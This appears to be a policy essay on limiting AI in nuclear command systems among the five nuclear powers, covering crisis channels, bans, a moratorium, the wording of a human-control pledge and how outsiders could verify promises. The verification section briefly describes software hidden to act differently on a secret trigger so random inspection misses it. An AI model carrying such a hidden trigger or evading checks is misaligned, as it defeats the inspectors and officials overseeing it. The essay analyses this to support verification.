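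Briefings on national policy could begin with statements that are already public. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). An American official could tell the other four which tasks this includes and excludes. A British official could report any results from research into the risks of AI in "sensitive applications", which the defence ministry said in 2025 was under way. Briefings could fail if each delegation only reads out published policy and takes no questions. Fear mapping would help, because a government would have to answer a specific worry. But the government that speaks first takes a risk, since a detailed account of its fears may reveal to a rival which of its weapons are easiest to find.

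#### A channel for incidents

Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). According to the American account, they would exchange views again by November. Lonergan regards the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, because it restrains neither country's AI and includes no verification or enforcement. It is still a change, since the two governments had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue after their meeting in May 2024 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

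The main doubt is whether anyone would answer a call. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response. If that takes days, as she says it may, a missile alarm would be over long before anyone answered.

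Standard messages might reduce the delay. Jiang wants a government to be able to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. If leaders approved those three messages in advance, a duty officer could send one within minutes, and "under investigation" would commit the government to very little. The five would also have to agree when a message was compulsory, perhaps whenever software acted on another state's military network without an order or a false warning caused nuclear forces to change their alert level. A dishonest government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, but probably only once or twice before the others stopped believing it.

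#### Tests, bans and a moratorium

An exchange of testing practices would be hard to staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has an institution that can evaluate AI models and also has authority over national security. The officers who run nuclear systems may not understand the tests, and the engineers who do may not be allowed to discuss those systems. Saltini's joint laboratory would face stronger resistance, because no government is likely to give a rival its warning software to attack. The five could practise on a made-up warning system with invented data, which would show them how the others look for faults, but not whether the others' real systems pass. Even the pass marks are sensitive, because an opponent who knows how weak a signal must be for the software to ignore it could design a missile or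 decoy to stay below that level.

A ban on named uses demands more, because a government has to give something up. It is easiest to check when the banned item is a vehicle, since others can watch its trials and the ships or bases that support it. But "autonomous" needs a careful definition, because a ballistic missile flies without human guidance after launch and a cruise missile can follow a programmed route to its target. A ban covering both would abolish most of the five arsenals, but exempting everything with a preset target might exempt every system the drafters were worried about. The ban on dual-capable platforms that Su and colleagues suggest would be harder still, because it would also restrict conventional forces.

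China might favour a different ban. According to Saltini, it has said that nuclear-weapon states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike one another's strategic assets. The United States would probably see such a ban as an attempt to restrict its conventional weapons, and no one could easily tell afterwards whether AI had helped guide a particular strike.

A moratorium is the hardest measure because a government would have to disclose which models it uses in nuclear command or ask the others to trust it. Saltini would apply it to large language models and other advanced models in the parts of NC3 where failure would do most harm. It would last until developers had made the models "entirely interpretable" and solved the models' technological risks. No one knows whether developers can meet that standard, so governments might regard the moratorium as a permanent ban and refuse to join.

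They could also obey it without becoming any safer, because nuclear planners could still receive a summary that a forbidden model wrote outside NC3. A more realistic first version might be a renewable two-year agreement covering only models that write or rank options for a leader during a nuclear crisis. It should apply to that advice whichever office produced it.

### Testing one sentence

If the five agreed that "humans will make every decision to use nuclear weapons," lawyers and engineers could interpret the statement very differently, even though it sounds complete. The statement resembles what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024.

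A warning classifier is software that sorts radar and satellite signals into missiles and everything else. It does not decide whether to use a weapon, so the promise to leave that decision to humans does not cover it. If the classifier mistook a research rocket for an attack and a president retaliated, the president's government would have kept its promise. The same would be true if the software discarded evidence of a false alarm before any officer saw it.

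A targeting recommender proposes targets or ways to strike them. The sentence covers the leader's final choice but not the list of options, so a human still decides even if the software leaves out the option of waiting. "Decision to use" might also mean only the decision whether to strike, which would allow software to assign the targets afterwards. Planners choose many targets long before a crisis, and Daryl Kimball warned in July 2026 that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of both these plans and decisions.

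Perimeter, Russia's system for passing on launch orders after an attack, complies with the sentence if duty officers must approve the orders, although officers in a bunker would then be deciding, not the president. Saltini writes that the Cold War powers generally thought such automation viable only when the people in charge could no longer act. If Perimeter can act alone, governments could still argue over whether switching it on in advance counts as a human decision, because the sentence does not specify when a human must decide.

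A person would presumably order Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo, to leave its submarine, which would satisfy the sentence. But at an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, the torpedo would take more than three days to travel 8,000 kilometres, and the war could end in that time. The sentence does not require Russia to be able to recall the torpedo, nor does it forbid the torpedo from choosing another target if the first is blocked.

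The five could deal with the ambiguity over Perimeter by adding a second sentence: "No system will send a launch order unless a person chooses, at that time, to send it."

| Case | First sentence alone | With the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier discards evidence that an alarm is false | Allowed | Allowed |
| A recommender leaves out the option of waiting | Allowed | Allowed |
| Perimeter sends orders after officers approve | Allowed | Allowed |
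| Perimeter sends orders alone, once switched on | Disputed | Ruled out |
| Poseidon changes its target on the way | Disputed | Disputed |

Even this short addition needs an agreed explanation. Communications equipment relays a launch order through several stations, so the five would have to make clear that machines may forward an order a person has just sent. Britain would want to protect its letters of last resort, in which a prime minister tells submarine commanders in advance what to do if an attack destroys the government. The letters would probably be allowed, because a commander would still have to read and act on them after the attack.

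A Russian refusal to sign would not prove that Perimeter is automatic, since Moscow might not want to discuss it. The text would need a separate sentence to close the gap over warnings. "No software will dismiss a possible missile launch before an officer has seen it" would be more practical than "An officer will see every signal", because sensors pick up far too many signals for officers to see them all. The software would still influence what counts as a possible launch.

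### What outsiders can verify

An inspector checking a promise about software would need to know that the program shown was the one in use, that it behaved as described even in untested situations, and that nobody would change it after the visit. Full access to the code would not establish all three, and it would show the inspector's country how to deceive the system.

Testing the program without seeing its code has limits too. Suppose it wrongly dismisses one real warning in 10,000. An inspector who tried 1,000 random cases would have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault (1 − 0.9999^1,000), and would need about 30,000 cases for a 95 per cent chance. If a dishonest government had made the program behave differently only when it received a secret signal, random tests would almost certainly miss that behaviour.

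Human control also depends partly on how much thought a person gives a decision. An officer may press a button to approve a warning after thinking hard or out of habit in four seconds, and the computer records the same approval either way. Inspectors therefore cannot tell whether an officer who gave a required approval had thought about the warning.

The five could still give one another some assurance without exposing NC3. The most useful evidence would probably concern physical barriers, such as the 2025 framework's proposed separation of launch command from warning and advice. A host could cover the nearby screens and show visitors the switch or key that a person must operate to send an order. The visitors would learn that the barrier existed, though they could not rule out another connection elsewhere. Su and colleagues mention past cooperation between nuclear-armed states on permissive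 action links, which stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. A government can explain how such a lock works without revealing the code.

A digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, could help show whether software had changed. Changing any part of the file changes the string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the program. A government could deposit the fingerprint of a small piece of software, such as the part that blocks a launch order until a person acts, and calculate it again when inspectors visit. The inspectors would have to trust the host's computer to calculate it correctly, because the host would not let them bring their own. Specialists in warhead inspection have struggled with the same problem for decades. The method also works only for software that rarely changes, which rules out most AI models under active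 development.

Drills could provide evidence of how well officers check advice from AI systems. Each government could insert false advice into its own exercises and tell the others how often officers rejected it. A rejection rate of 90 per cent would be reassuring, while 20 per cent would suggest that the human check was mostly a formality. A government could report false figures, but to produce genuine ones it would have to run the drills, and these might be more useful than the figures.

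National audits would help in a similar way, especially if the auditors answered to a legislature or court that could embarrass the government. Such oversight is more plausible in the United States, Britain and France than in Russia or China. Contracts, budgets and press reports would also expose American cheating sooner than Chinese or Russian cheating. American negotiators could reasonably ask China and Russia for more official disclosure in return, though they might not get it.

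These methods suit modest promises better than strict ones. For example, they could support a claim that a person must act before an order goes out, but could not rule out that a banned language model had influenced that person's briefing.

### Signs of progress by the end of 2028

The governments' actions are better evidence of success than an absence of accidents. Suppose that, without talks, AI would cause one serious false alarm every ten years on average. The chance of two years without one would be about 82 per cent (e^−0.2). If the talks halved the risk, that chance would rise only to about 90 per cent, so two years without a false alarm would be weak evidence that the talks had worked.

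| What to watch | Progress | A weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the P5 chair | Two successive chairs list AI in nuclear command as a subject discussed | A mention of "emerging technologies" |
| Russia's position | An official text promises human approval before launch | Articles by Russian experts |
| Shared terms | A draft list with matching Chinese and Russian versions | A decision to consider definitions |
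| Crisis channel | Named duty offices that test it on a schedule | An announcement that the channel exists |
| National policies | China or Russia states which steps software may not take | Another general promise of human control |
| Delegations | Officers from warning centres attend | Diplomats read prepared statements |

The Russian text would be the most important of these for a joint statement, and the tests of the channel would be the easiest to confirm. Two dates can serve as deadlines. France will probably hand over the chair of the P5 process in 2027, and the next preparatory meeting for an NPT review conference is due in 2028. If AI has appeared in neither chair's report by then, the five have probably not begun sustained work on it. Requiring finished glossary entries would be too strict a test, because the five wrote the earlier editions slowly.

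The gap of more than two years after May 2024 is a useful baseline for the American–Chinese channel. Two official meetings within twelve months would be a clear improvement, particularly if the same officials attended both. A meeting held on schedule soon after an arms sale to Taiwan or new American export controls would be a better sign.

The strongest evidence that the measures were being kept would be a government telling the others, before they asked, that one of its own programs had falsely reported an attack, even though admitting this was embarrassing. Outsiders might not learn of the disclosure for years.
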